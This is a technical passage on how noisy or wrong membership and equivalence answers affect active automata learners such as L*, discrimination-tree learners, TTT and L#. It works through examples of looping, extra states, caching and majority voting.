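Raising the noise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, raises the learned automaton's error rate about two-thousandfold. At 1% it is wrong about twelve times as often as the device it learned from, while at 0.1% it is wrong about a sixteenth as often. Ye and colleagues put the threshold between reducing and amplifying the noise at around 0.25%, but the exact value is uncertain. The state counts come from a separate experiment on sixty automata, in which the gain at 0.25% was 2.6 instead of 0.75. The target sizes for the first three columns are also unclear,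 because the 2022 version gives the same averages for targets of 10 to 50 states, while the journal version gives a range of 20 to 60.

Noise in the letters produced a similar pattern. The average gain was 39.5 where the noise changed the classification of 0.05% to 0.1% of words, but below 0.2 where it changed more than 0.5%.

### Structured noise

To create structured errors, Ye and colleagues gave each letter a number and added up the numbers in each word. The device accepted every word of the original language and every other word whose total was zero or less. The learner never removed this noise. The average gain stayed between 0.48 and 0.72 even when the device differed from the original on only 0.025% of words, and the learned automaton was closer to the device than to the original.

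A plausible mechanism is that structured errors affect related words together. An extra state that explains one error also predicts others, so further tests confirm it. A state added to explain a single random flip doesn't help predict where the next flip will be.

Ye and colleagues connect this with their theorem that random noise almost surely destroys the structure of the language. A simple program, by contrast, can compute the language with the counter. One further experiment supports the connection. The theorem guarantees that letter noise produces a language that is not recursively enumerable for some automata, but not for others. At the lowest noise level, the average gain was 11.1 for the first group and 1.2 for the second, though these averages come from only 16 and 36 cases. But the theorem can't be the whole explanation, because it holds for every p between 0 and 1. The language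 is just as unstructured at 0.1% noise, where the learner does well, as at 1%, where it fails badly.

A milder result comes from a protocol in which no valid word begins with aaa. The noisy device accepted each word beginning with aaa with probability one half. Across about 300 cases, the learned automata were on average closer to the original, which rejects all these words, than to a variant that accepts them all. The distance to the variant was only 1.2 to 1.3 times the distance to the original.

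### Why good approximation is compatible with extra states

These results are compatible with the single-error analysis, in which one wrong answer is enough to prevent success, because the two use different standards. L* has to return an automaton that classifies every word correctly, so one misclassified word means failure. The experiments weight each misclassified word by its probability.

Under the distribution that Ye and colleagues used, with a two-letter alphabet, the word b has a probability of about 0.5%, and a particular 20-letter word has a probability of about 8 in a billion. The 23-state automaton for the even-a language would therefore count as practically perfect, although one wrong answer added 21 of its states. An error on b adds only two states but misclassifies far more of the random words than an error on a long word, which adds many states and barely lowers accuracy.

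The state counts in the experiments fit this account. At 0.1% noise the learned automata had 67 states on average, while the targets had between 20 and 60. Ye and colleagues then saved the hypothesis every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that was almost as good as the last. This reduced the average to 45 states and left the gain about the same, so roughly a third of the states added almost nothing to accuracy. At 1% noise the same procedure removed less than one state on average.

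Stopping early also limits the number of extra states. The device can flip any number of 99-letter words, each of which could by itself justify up to 100 extra states, but a run stopped after 250 rounds adds at most 250. An exact learner can't limit extra states this way, because it may stop only when the teacher answers "yes".

Stopping early can still leave a bad hypothesis. In the even-a run, the first hypothesis after the wrong answer misclassified half of all nonempty words, and the learner had to add more states to confine the error to b. At 1% noise, the learner keeps getting new wrong answers before it has confined the effects of the old ones, which may be why the learned automata do so much worse than the device.

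The gain also depended on the length of the test words. At 0.5% noise, it rose from 0.08 to 0.97 when the average length fell from 999 letters to 9. This fits with errors on long words doing more harm, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the same distribution also determines how much each mistake counts. At 0.1% noise, the gain was highest at an average of 199 letters and fell to 2.3 at 9 letters. Ye and colleagues suggest that very short words don't distinguish languages well enough, while very long ones lead the learner to fit the noise.

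They leave open whether other variants of L* would behave similarly. The threshold near 0.25% applies to this learner and these settings, and is not a general limit on approximate learning. Ron and Rubinfeld (1995), in *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches arbitrarily high precision under the uniform distribution, even when the teacher's errors are persistent and occur at random at any fixed rate below one half.

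## Why the same counterexample keeps coming back

After receiving the wrong answer 0 for b, L* reached a three-state hypothesis that still rejected b. The teacher in that run always returned a shortest counterexample, so it returned b again. L* could not use this counterexample and kept proposing the same automaton for the rest of the run.

### Two languages and no automaton for both

When a teacher is persistently wrong about a single word w, as in the account by Angluin and colleagues, its membership answers match a language L′ that differs from the target L only on w, while its equivalence answers match L.

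L* stops only when the teacher accepts a hypothesis that also fits the table. Once the table contains the wrong answer for w, no automaton can satisfy both. (If L* happens to find the target before it asks about w, the error does no harm.)

L* keeps running because the sources disagree. Angluin and colleagues also study languages with finitely many exceptions, where both kinds of answer describe the same altered language. If b were a genuine exception to the even-a rule, L* would receive the same membership answers as before, but the teacher would accept the four-state automaton for L′ and the run would end.

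Angluin and colleagues also define a lenient equivalence query for teachers who sometimes answer "I don't know". The teacher says "yes" if the hypothesis and the target differ only on words that received "I don't know", and otherwise has to pick a counterexample from the other words. A similar rule for wrong answers would let L* stop at L′. But they keep the strict rule for errors, so the final automaton has to be right even on words whose membership answers are wrong.

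A programming decision can also make the two sources disagree. In *Dealing with findCounterExample method*, a discussion thread about the open-source automata learning library LearnLib, a contributor warns against changing only the equivalence query (EQ). For example, it might return words with "bad" symbols as counterexamples while the membership query (MQ) still accepts them. Then "MQ says 'yes', EQ says 'no'", which LearnLib's algorithms do not allow. The contributor suggests keeping the regular equivalence check and filtering the membership answers so that they reject words with bad symbols.

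### The loop step by step

When b returns as the counterexample to the three-state hypothesis, L* adds b and its prefixes to the chosen prefixes, but the only ones, ε and b, are already there. Their extensions already have rows and every cell is filled, so the table doesn't change. It is still closed and consistent, and L* builds the same hypothesis from it.

| Equivalence query | States in the hypothesis | Counterexample | New membership queries | Change to the table |
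|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | b | 6 | b becomes a chosen prefix, a becomes a suffix |
| 2 | 3 | b | 0 | none |
| 3 | 3 | b | 0 | none |

L*'s next step depends only on its table and the teacher's reply. Neither has changed since the previous round, so the fourth round and all later ones repeat the third. The termination proof does not apply, because the cell for b holds 0, the same value the hypothesis gives.

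The counterexample b changed the table the first time, when b was only an extension. A wrongly answered word can add rows this way only once, because L* makes all its prefixes chosen prefixes the first time it comes back as a counterexample. The run with the wrong 1 for a gets stuck in the same way, because its second hypothesis still accepts a, and both a and ε are already chosen prefixes.

A teacher who returns other counterexamples first can only postpone the loop. With aab as the second counterexample, L* reached a hypothesis with four states:

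| State | Accepting | After letter a | After letter b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (start) | yes | a | b |
| a | no | aa | a |
| b | no | a | aa |
| aa | yes | a | aa |

The only transition into the state b comes from the start state on the letter b, and no transition leads back to the start, so b is the only word that ends in that state. Every other nonempty word ends in the state a or the state aa, which track parity correctly. The hypothesis differs from the target only on b, so b is the only counterexample the teacher can return. All prefixes of b are already chosen prefixes, so adding them changes nothing and the teacher returns b again.

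Angluin and colleagues also use, in a general proof, the fact that once a learner proposes the target with the wrongly answered words flipped, only those words can be counterexamples. L* reaches this hypothesis quickly because each counterexample other than w adds at least one distinct row. For the even-a language, L′ has |w| + 3 states, so the teacher can return at most |w| + 2 counterexamples other than w, or 22 for a 20-letter word.

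Short counterexamples normally reduce the number of questions L* asks, but here they make its final automaton less accurate. Because b is shorter than any other word that the three-state hypothesis misclassifies, the teacher keeps returning b and never returns aab, so L* never reaches the more accurate four-state automaton. A teacher that chose counterexamples at random would usually return a longer word first, and L* would get stuck later, at an automaton that is wrong only on b.

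### Repetition, growth and delay

One persistent error, or any finite number of them, makes the learner loop forever with an unchanged table. If several words have wrong answers, the teacher may alternate between them, so the counterexample can differ from round to round while the hypothesis stays the same.

If the errors are scattered over all words, L* has no final automaton to get stuck at, so the hypothesis keeps growing. In the experiments of *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, the equivalence test rarely accepted a hypothesis, so most runs reached the limit of 250 rounds. Without noise, each run would have needed only as many rounds as its target has states, at most 60. During a run, this growth is hard to tell from ordinary progress on a large target.

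A learner can recover from a transient error only if it repeats the affected query. A variant of L* could repeat the membership query for every counterexample and overwrite the stored answer. When b first comes back as a counterexample, this learner queries b again and receives the correct answer, 1. The row of b then equals the row of ε. After two more membership queries, for ba and bb, the learner proposes the correct two-state automaton. The error has added one equivalence query and three membership queries.

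If each repeated query has an independent 5% chance of a wrong answer, b comes back a second time in one run out of 20 and a third time in one out of 400. L* itself never repeats a query, so even a transient error makes it loop.

### When the equivalence answers are unreliable too

In all these runs the equivalence answers were correct. In practice, such answers often come from tests on the same system that answers the membership queries. When Ferreira and colleagues ran conventional learners on noisy systems, 89.1% of all tests checked hypotheses, so most opportunities for a wrong answer arose in those tests.

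Suppose a learner tests its hypotheses on sample words, using the same source that answers its membership queries, and that this source is persistently wrong about b. The membership and equivalence answers then both describe L′. The tests find counterexamples such as aab, and L* grows to four states. The hypothesis then matches L′, so no sample word can reveal a disagreement. Even if the sample includes b, the source answers 0 and the hypothesis also rejects it. L* receives a "yes" and stops, with twice as many states as it needs and a wrong classification of b. With correct equivalence answers, the same error would have kept L* running forever, which is easier to notice.

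A sampled test can also end the loop by luck when its classifications are reliable. With the word distribution of Ye and colleagues for two letters, and Angluin's sample sizes for a tolerance of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the third equivalence query, which is the first for the four-state hypothesis, uses 508 words. The sample has about a 92% chance of containing b, which sends L* into the loop. Otherwise the test finds no counterexample and L* stops. Because the samples get larger in every round, L* has only about a 25% chance of ever escaping this way. It may therefore loop forever even though the four-state automaton misclassifies just 0.5% of random words, which is within the tolerance.

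In the run with the wrong 0 for b, each hypothesis is more accurate than the one before, so the earlier a false "yes" comes, the less accurate the final hypothesis is. Chen and colleagues tested their learner with an equivalence answerer that sometimes misses a counterexample.

The effect of a false counterexample depends on the membership answer for the same word. Suppose L* has found the correct two-state automaton for the even-a language, and the teacher wrongly returns bb, which the hypothesis correctly accepts. If the membership answers are right, L* makes b and bb chosen prefixes, queries ba, bb, bba and bbb, and arrives at the same automaton. L* uses only the word from a counterexample, so the false classification does not enter the table. But if the teacher keeps returning bb, L* loops again, this time with a correct hypothesis and table.

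The result is worse if the false counterexample comes from a test on a source that is persistently wrong about bb. L* then queries the same source about bb and stores a 0. The prefixes ε and b have equal rows, but appending b to each gives prefixes whose rows differ (1 for b, 0 for bb), so L* adds the suffix b and separates ε from b. L* has now discarded a correct automaton, and further counterexamples can lead it to the automaton for the new L′, which has five states.

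If the learner keeps test answers and membership answers in one cache, a transient error in the test can store the same wrong 0. Without a cache, L* would ask about bb again and probably get the right answer. Learners that take the classification from the counterexample itself would store the false 0 even if a membership query would have returned the right answer.

### Signs of a loop

When all answers are correct, a counterexample in L* is always a word without a stored answer, because the hypothesis reproduces every stored answer. For the same reason a counterexample never returns once its correct answer is in the table. Each counterexample also adds at least one distinct row, so no hypothesis appears twice, and the k-th hypothesis has at least k states. Any exception to these rules proves that some answer was wrong. In the run with the wrong 0 for b, the exceptions appear one after another:

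| Sign | Equivalence query at which it first appears |
|---|---|
| The counterexample already has a stored answer | 1 |
| The same counterexample returns | 2 |
| L* proposes the same hypothesis again | 3 |
| L* has made more equivalence queries than its hypothesis has states | 4 |

A learner that checked each counterexample against its stored answers would thus discover the problem before it added a third state.

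A repeated counterexample is weaker evidence of a wrong answer in learners that extract only one suffix from it, because they may need the same word several times even when every answer is correct. If a counterexample reveals no wrong transition, Chen and colleagues' learner at first records only the word's correct classification. If the same word comes back, the learner adds all the word's suffixes as columns, on the assumption that the existing suffixes cannot isolate the misclassified state.

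An unchanged hypothesis is a more general sign than a repeated counterexample, because it also covers a teacher that alternates between several wrong words. In the LearnLib example, infinitely many words contain a bad symbol, so the counterexample could be new in every round. L* would then keep adding rows to its table without ever adding a state.

Checking for a repeated hypothesis takes little computation. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using hash fingerprints and counters to record how often each hypothesis appears, but they do this to choose the most frequent one as the final model. In a loop like the one on b, that rule would select the automaton on which L* is stuck. The frequency of a hypothesis is therefore informative only if the learner can revise its stored answers.

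A repeated counterexample and an unchanged hypothesis prove that the teacher's answers contradict each other, but they don't show which answer is wrong. Both occur whether the teacher wrongly keeps returning bb as a counterexample or gives a wrong membership answer for b.

A hypothesis that keeps growing may show none of these signs, because each round can bring a new counterexample and make the hypothesis larger. The usual safeguard is to limit the length of the run, as Ferreira and colleagues did with a cap of 10 million queries. A run that stays far below its limit may still have failed. In their experiments on large noisy systems, the conventional learners had low query counts because many runs failed early, with a wrong hypothesis.

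## Wrong answers in counterexample search and in tree-based learners

L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to its table. A 60-letter counterexample over two letters can add about 120 rows, each with a cell in every column. Rivest and Schapire showed in 1993 that a single suffix of the counterexample is enough, and that a binary search can find it with about six membership queries for 60 letters. Later learners adopted this search or a similar one, and several also replaced the table with a tree. These learners need fewer answers than L*, but each answer affects more of the result.

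### How the binary search finds a suffix

In this variant of L*, all chosen prefixes have different rows, so each state of the hypothesis has exactly one chosen prefix. Let w be a counterexample with m letters. For any i from 0 to m, the learner can run the hypothesis on the first i letters of w, replace those letters with the chosen prefix of the state it reaches, and ask about the resulting word. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) write α(i) for the answer in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*.

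At position 0 the learner replaces nothing, so α(0) is the answer for w. At position m it replaces the whole word, so α(m) is the hypothesis's classification of w. These two answers differ because w is a counterexample, so at least one pair of neighbouring positions must also have different answers. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (Isberner and Steffen, 2014) describes the task as finding such a pair in a sequence of 0s and 1s that starts with 0 and ends with 1. The learner checks the middle position, keeps the half whose ends differ, and repeats.

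The two words at such a break end in the same suffix v. In one, v follows a chosen prefix u and a letter c. In the other, v follows the chosen prefix of the state that the hypothesis reaches on uc. The hypothesis treats these two beginnings as equivalent, but v distinguishes them. Van Heerdt and colleagues note that adding v as a column either separates two existing rows or makes the table not closed, so the hypothesis has to grow.

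For example, the language of all words over the single letter a whose length is divisible by 3 has three residuals. The learner records 1 for ε, 0 for a and 0 for aa, and proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only ε. The teacher returns aaaaaa as a counterexample.

| Position | Letters read | Replaced with | Word to ask about | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | ε | aaaaaa | 1 |
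| 1 | a | a | aaaaaa | 1 |
| 2 | aa | a | aaaaa | 0 |
| 3 | aaa | a | aaaa | 0 |
| 4 | aaaa | a | aaa | 1 |
| 5 | aaaaa | a | aa | 0 |
| 6 | aaaaaa | a | a | 0 |

The answers at the two ends are 1 and 0. The answer at position 3 is 0, so the learner continues between positions 0 and 3. Position 1 gives 1 and position 2 gives 0, so the break is between them, and the letters after position 2 form the suffix aaaa. This suffix separates aa from a, because aaaaaa is in the language and aaaaa is not. With the new column, aa gets its own row, and the next hypothesis is the correct three-state automaton.

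### When the counterexample's own answer is wrong

Suppose the stored answer for aaaaaa is 0. Both ends of the sequence are now 0, but the search requires them to differ. The result depends on how the program moves the ends. If it moves the left end whenever the middle value matches the left value, the search goes to position 3, then to position 4, and returns the suffix aa. This is a genuine distinguishing suffix, but the search finds it only by luck, because the sequence contains other breaks.

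If the program instead moves the right end whenever the middle agrees with it, the search stops between positions 0 and 1 and returns aaaaa. The words at those positions are both aaaaaa, so the suffix separates nothing and the hypothesis stays the same. The teacher can then return the same counterexample forever. Taking α(0) from the teacher's reply would not help this program, because position 1 would still get the stored 0 for the same word. Isberner and Steffen remark that the search is tricky to implement correctly even when the answers are correct.

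In the even-a language with the wrong answer 0 for b, the search finds no break in the counterexample b. This counterexample has only two positions, and the first hypothesis sends b to the state a, so the learner compares the stored answer for b with the answer for a. Because both are 0, the learner is stuck at its first hypothesis, whereas L* reached the more accurate three-state hypothesis before it started to loop.

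### A wrong answer during the search

Now suppose the teacher answers correctly for aaaaaa but wrongly answers 1 for aaaaa. The search again checks positions 3, 1 and 2, but position 2 now gives 1, so the break appears to lie between positions 2 and 3. The search returns the suffix aaa, which seems to separate aa from a because the answers for aaaaa and aaaa are 1 and 0. Both answers should be 0, so the suffix does not actually separate aa from a.

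A wrong answer has this effect only if the search ends next to it. If the teacher had wrongly answered 1 for aaaa instead, the search would have continued to positions 4 and 5 and returned the suffix a, which does separate a from aa. But many sequences contain only one genuine break, and a wrong answer then makes the search keep the half without it and end next to the error.

The effect of adding the column aaa depends on whether the learner asks about aaaaa again to fill it. If it does and gets the correct 0, the rows of a and aa are still equal, so the new column splits nothing and the learner proposes the same hypothesis again. This wastes one equivalence query and leaves a useless column in the table. If the next counterexample is aaaaaa, a second search with correct answers finds aaaa.

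If the learner takes the wrong answer from a cache, the table looks like this:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix aaa |
|---|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 0 | 0 |
| aa (chosen) | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| aaa | 1 | 1 |

The learner separates a from aa on false evidence, but the two prefixes do have different residuals. It proposes the correct three-state automaton, the teacher answers "yes", and the run ends. One wrong answer, even a persistent one, therefore does not always prevent the learner from finding the correct automaton.

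In the original L*, the hypothesis agrees with every cell of the table, including the wrong ones, so this could not have happened. The proof of that property is by induction on suffix length and requires every ending of a column's suffix to be a column too. Here the table has a column for aaa but not for aa or a, so the hypothesis can reject aaaaa even though the table contains a 1 for it.

### A check that discards the correct automaton

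Some learners compare each hypothesis with their stored answers before they ask the teacher. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which checks the hypothesis against all past answers. TTT, a tree-based learner from *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014), checks it against the answers in its tree. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample and saves an equivalence query, with no downside if the stored answers are correct.

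With the wrong 1 for aaaaa, such a check rejects the correct automaton. If the table-based learner above makes it and treats aaaaa as a counterexample, the binary search first returns the suffix aa and then the suffix a:

| States | Lengths that the hypothesis accepts | Agrees with the stored 1 for aaaaa |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Divisible by 3 | No |
| 4 | Divisible by 3, with one redundant state | No |
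| 6 | Remainder 0, 3 or 5 when divided by 6 | Yes |

The learner shows the teacher only the six-state automaton, which is wrong. It had the correct automaton twice and discarded it both times. Further counterexamples can make its automaton grow to nine states, the maximum when the target has three states and the error is on a five-letter word.

### One wrong answer in a discrimination tree

Kearns and Vazirani replaced the observation table with a discrimination tree in 1994. Each inner node holds a suffix, and each leaf holds the chosen prefix of one state. To find the state for a word u, the learner starts at the root. At each inner node, it asks about u followed by the node's suffix and moves to the 0-child or the 1-child according to the answer, until it reaches a leaf. The learner also uses this procedure, called sifting, to set the transitions. The letter c leads from the state with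 prefix u to the leaf reached by sifting uc.

*Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva, 2022) gives the algorithm in pseudocode. On the language of words with an even number of *a*'s, the learner gets the answer 1 for ε and proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample *a*. The learner then builds a tree with the suffix ε at the root, the leaf *a* on the 0-side and the leaf ε on the 1-side. When it sifts four words through this tree, the teacher wrongly answers 0 for *b*.

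| Transition | Word | Answer at the root | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ε on a | a | 0 | a |
| From ε on b | b | 0 (wrong) | a |
| From a on a | aa | 1 | ε |
| From a on b | ab | 0 | a |

The word b arrives at the wrong leaf, which gives the same two-state hypothesis as in L*.

An error made while sifting can set a wrong transition but cannot add a state by itself, because sifting always ends at an existing leaf. In a table, a wrong cell can add a state, as the wrong 1 for bbabb did in the four-state language. A tree with the suffixes ε, b and bb from top to bottom would have sifted bba to the correct leaf after asking about only bba and bbab, so it would never have asked about bbabb. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) names skipping such queries as the advantage of the tree, since L* queries every combination of prefix and suffix. But a tree also lacks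 a table's further columns, which could contradict a wrong answer.

If the teacher returns b as a counterexample, the learner compares, for each prefix of b, the leaf it reaches by sifting with the leaf for the state that the hypothesis reaches. If the error is persistent, both are a for the prefix b, so the learner finds no difference, the tree stays the same, and the run loops. Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva guarantee a new leaf only for counterexamples with at least two letters. That is enough when the answers are correct, because the learner has sifted every one-letter word directly and the hypothesis classifies them all correctly. The wrong answer for b creates a one-letter counterexample that correct answers would have ruled out.

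If the teacher returns bb instead, the learner uses the suffix b to split the leaf a into two leaves, a and b, because ab is outside the language and bb is in it. This split is correct, but the root still wrongly separates b from ε. With three leaves, the learner builds the same three-state automaton that L* proposed second.

The pseudocode sifts every transition again in each round. If the wrong answer for b was transient and there is no cache, the learner asks about b again after the first counterexample, gets 1 and corrects the transition without looking for an error. Once b has its own leaf, asking again still redirects the transition from ε on b back to ε, but the leaf b stays in the tree as a state that no word reaches.

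TTT can also replace a spurious suffix. It treats a suffix taken directly from a counterexample as temporary and later substitutes one that it forms by putting a letter in front of a suffix it has already made final. Isberner and colleagues introduced this step to remove redundant letters, but in the divisible-by-3 example it could also replace aaa with a, which separates a from aa on correct answers. However, in the run that Isberner and colleagues trace, TTT first resolves disagreements between the hypothesis and the tree, and it may have discarded the correct automaton before it replaces any suffixes. The replacement does not help with the wrong 0 for b either, because the suffix at the root is ε, which is already final.

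### One wrong answer in L#

L# keeps every answer in an observation tree, which has a node for each prefix of every queried word. Vaandrager and colleagues describe the algorithm for Mealy machines, which output a symbol after each letter. For automata that accept or reject, each node can hold the answer for its word. Two nodes are apart if the tree records different answers for the same suffix after each. The basis is a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, each of which becomes a state. The frontier contains their one-letter extensions. When a frontier node is apart from every basis node, L# moves it into the basis.

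On the even-a language, L# records 1 for ε, 0 for a and a wrong 0 for b, so both a and b are apart from ε. If L# moves a into the basis first, the hypothesis sends the letter b to the state a, as before, because the node b is not apart from a.

If the teacher returns the counterexample b, L# looks for a prefix of it at which the tree node and the hypothesis state are apart. No such prefix exists while the stored answer for b is 0, so L# cannot process the counterexample. If the teacher returns bb instead, the recorded answers for ab and bb differ, so b is also apart from a, and L# moves b into the basis as a third state.

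Vaandrager and colleagues prove that two nodes that are apart cannot represent the same state of the target, and that nodes that are apart stay apart as new answers arrive. The first result depends on correct answers and fails for ε and b. The second still holds, so the false difference between them is permanent.

False differences also affect where L# places other nodes. After the counterexample aab, the suffix b separates ε from aa, because the stored answer for b is 0 and the answer for aab is 1. When a frontier node could match either ε or aa, L# queries that node followed by b. If the node is a word in the language, the correct answer is 1, so the node is apart from ε and L# assigns it to aa. As a result, no transition in the four-state automaton leads back to the start state.

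The wrong answer also raises the limit on the length of the run. Vaandrager and colleagues define a measure of progress that grows with the number of basis nodes, known transitions, and pairs of basis and frontier nodes that are apart. For n states and k letters, it cannot exceed n(n + 1)/2 + kn + (n − 1)(kn + 1), which is 12 for the even-a language. With the wrong answer for b, L# is learning the four-state language L′, so the limit rises to 45.

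### What a corrected answer can undo

Suppose the learner discovers the error after it has built three states, and changes the stored answer for b to 1.

| Data structure | Immediate effect of the correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Observation table | The rows of b and ε become equal | b as a chosen prefix, and the added suffix |
| Discrimination tree | None until the learner sifts b again | The leaf b and the split that created it |
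| Observation tree of L# | b and ε are no longer apart | b in the basis |

The table computes its rows from the cells, and L# uses the recorded answers to compute which nodes are apart, so both can recompute their comparisons. A discrimination tree keeps only the result of each comparison, as the position of a leaf. In *A research agenda for active automata learning*, Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026) see potential for learners like L# to handle non-deterministic observations gracefully. The way L# stores answers supports this view, but the published algorithm has no rule for removing a node from the basis.

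Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva designed a procedure for pruning a discrimination tree when software changes between versions. It sifts the chosen prefix of every leaf again and removes each leaf whose prefix no longer sifts to it. With the corrected answer, b sifts to ε, so the procedure removes the leaf b, leaving the correct two-leaf tree. In tests on automata that changed partway through, their learner needed 25 to 30% fewer queries than an earlier adaptive version of L*. Those changes happened at known moments, whereas the moment of a wrong answer is usually unknown.

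Most learners have no such procedure. Ferreira and colleagues tested L*, Kearns–Vazirani, TTT and L# under noise and found that none was clearly best. They write that a learner must rebuild its entire internal structure after a conflict. They mention that removing only the affected part would be faster, but each algorithm would need its own method for doing so.

Pruning can also remove a state that the target needs. In the divisible-by-3 example, suppose a tree separates a from aa by the suffix aaa, and the learner corrects the answer for aaaaa to 0. The prefix aa now sifts to the leaf a, so pruning removes the leaf aa. The correct three-state automaton shrinks back to the two-state automaton that accepts only ε, and the learner needs another counterexample to recover the third state. In a table, the same correction makes the rows of a and aa equal, but both remain chosen prefixes. Their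 extensions aa and aaa still have different rows, so a learner that keeps the consistency check of L* adds the suffix a. This suffix separates a from aa using correct answers, without another equivalence query.

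## Caching, repeated asking and re-checking stored answers

Correcting a wrong answer late can leave extra states, suffixes or chosen prefixes behind. Keeping wrong answers out of the learner's data structure is safer, but how much protection a run needs depends on how many questions the learner asks.

### How likely a run is to meet an error

If each answer is independently wrong with probability e, the chance that all N answers are correct is (1 − e)^N. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that all 200 answers to 200 questions are correct is about 13%.

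| Error rate per answer | No error in 20 questions | No error in 200 questions | No error in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% | practically zero |

For a 95% chance that 1,000 answers are all correct, the answerer can make only about one mistake in 20,000 answers.

When tests replace the equivalence query, their answers can also be wrong. *AALpy* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) reports a run in which the Python library of that name learned a five-state automaton using 20 membership queries and 100 test words. With a 1% error rate per answer, the chance of no error would have been 82% for the membership queries alone and 30% for the whole run.

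A run can survive an error, as one did in the divisible-by-3 example, but without any guarantee.

### What a cache changes

A cache stores each answer and returns it when the learner asks about the same word again. One word can fill several cells, as bbb does in the table for the four-state language. If the learner asked separately for each cell, it could get 1 for bbb in one row and 0 in another. No automaton could reproduce such a table, so the proof that the hypothesis agrees with every cell would no longer hold.

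The cache rules this out, and it also gives the answerer fewer chances to make a mistake. If errors are transient and occur 1% of the time, asking about bbb three times has about a 3% chance of producing at least one wrong cell, while asking once has a 1% chance. But if that single answer is wrong, the cache keeps the error and repeats it in all three cells, so nothing in the table contradicts it.

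AALpy caches input sequences and their outputs in a tree, which it updates during both learning and equivalence tests. In the five-state run, the cache saved 18 membership queries, almost half of the total. The cache can also answer queries about any prefix of a word the system has already read, because the system reports an output after every letter.

One faulty test can therefore supply many wrong answers. Suppose a lost message puts the system in the wrong state at the third letter of a 20-letter word. The outputs for up to 18 prefixes may then be wrong, and the cache will return them whenever the learner asks about those prefixes. In the five-state run, the test words averaged about 12 letters and the membership queries about 4, so noise in individual letters had more chances to cause such errors in a test than in a membership query.

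A shared cache also carries errors from tests to the learner in LearnLib, the Java library. In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen build an example in which the learner and the main equivalence test both query the same cached source.

### When a new answer contradicts the cache

If the system gives one yes or no per word and every question goes through the cache, no later answer can contradict a stored one. Comparing answers would therefore never reveal the wrong 0 for b in the even-a run.

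A system that reports after every letter gives the learner another chance to catch a wrong answer, because each longer query repeats its prefixes. After the wrong 0 for b, L* asks about ba, bb, baa and bba. The system would report on b again in each query, and if the error was transient, the first of these reports would probably reveal it.

The tool then needs a rule for handling the contradiction. Frohme and colleagues and Muškardin and colleagues present caches as a way to save queries. Ferreira and colleagues note that the literature rarely discusses caches, although researchers use them in experiments. They contrast LearnLib's caches, which avoid repeated queries, with their own revisable store, which also resets the learner after a conflict.

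When a new answer contradicts the stored one, the simplest rules are to keep the old answer, replace it with the new one, or stop with an error message. If errors are independent, the first answer is wrong and the second right with probability e(1 − e), and the reverse has the same probability. Each of the two conflicting answers is therefore wrong half the time, however small e is. A third answer is right with probability 1 − e, so asking once more is much better than automatically keeping or replacing the stored answer.

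Replacing a stored answer isn't enough if the learner has already used the old one to create a state. If the learner stops instead, the user at least finds out that the answers are unreliable.

### Asking repeatedly and taking the majority

A learner can also repeat every question before it stores an answer. Sakakibara (1991), in *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise*, studied a model in which each answer is wrong with some probability, independently each time a question is asked. Angluin and colleagues summarise the method as repeating each query often enough to establish the correct answer with high probability, and they call it "eminently sensible" for answers that travel through a medium with random, independent errors. It works for any learner that uses queries, because the learner doesn't have to change.

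Majority voting is a simple way to do this. Suppose the learner asks about a word k times and stores the most frequent answer. The expected share of wrong answers is e. The vote can go wrong only if that share reaches one half, which means exceeding its expected value by at least 1/2 − e. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

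exp(−2k(1/2 − e)²).

If the run needs answers for N different words, the chance that at least one vote goes wrong is at most N times as large. To keep it below d, the learner needs

k ≥ ln(N/d) / (2(1/2 − e)²).

For an error rate of 10%, 1,000 words and a 5% risk of failure, the numerator is ln(20,000), or about 9.9, and the denominator is 0.32. The learner has to ask about each word 31 times, so the run grows from 1,000 questions to 31,000. The number of repeats grows slowly with the number of words, and with 10,000 words the learner would have to ask about each one 39 times. An error rate close to one half increases the repeats far more.

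| Error rate per answer | Repeats per word for 1,000 words and a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 21 |
| 10% | 31 |
| 30% | 124 |
| 40% | 496 |
| 45% | 1,981 |

These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality covers every error rate with one simple formula. For e = 10%, the exact binomial probabilities show that 15 repeats are enough.

The formula requires N, which the learner doesn't know in advance. The learner can instead allow the i-th new word a risk of d/(i(i + 1)). These risks add up to no more than d, however long the run lasts. In the example, the first word then needs 12 repeats and the thousandth needs 53.

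The learner also needs to estimate the error rate e, and can do so by asking about each word in a sample twice. If errors are independent, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% share of changed answers suggests an error rate of 10%. This estimate misses persistent errors, because the answerer repeats them.

### Voting in practice

In the forum post *Upgrading from 0.7*, a LearnLib user describes a system that behaves unpredictably about 10% of the time, for instance because a packet goes missing. The user wrote a cache and a separate "Probabilistic Oracle" that runs each query several times and returns the most frequent answer.

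The cache should sit between the learner and the voting component, so that repeated queries reach the system and only the result of the vote is stored. If the cache sat between the voting component and the system, every repeat after the first would return the stored first answer, and the unanimous vote would be no more reliable than a single query.

Repeating a question also requires a way to return the system to its starting state. AALpy resets the system before each query. Angluin and colleagues mention a robot that maps its environment with faulty sensors and cannot be reset. Any action may take the robot somewhere else, so it has no simple way to ask the same question again.

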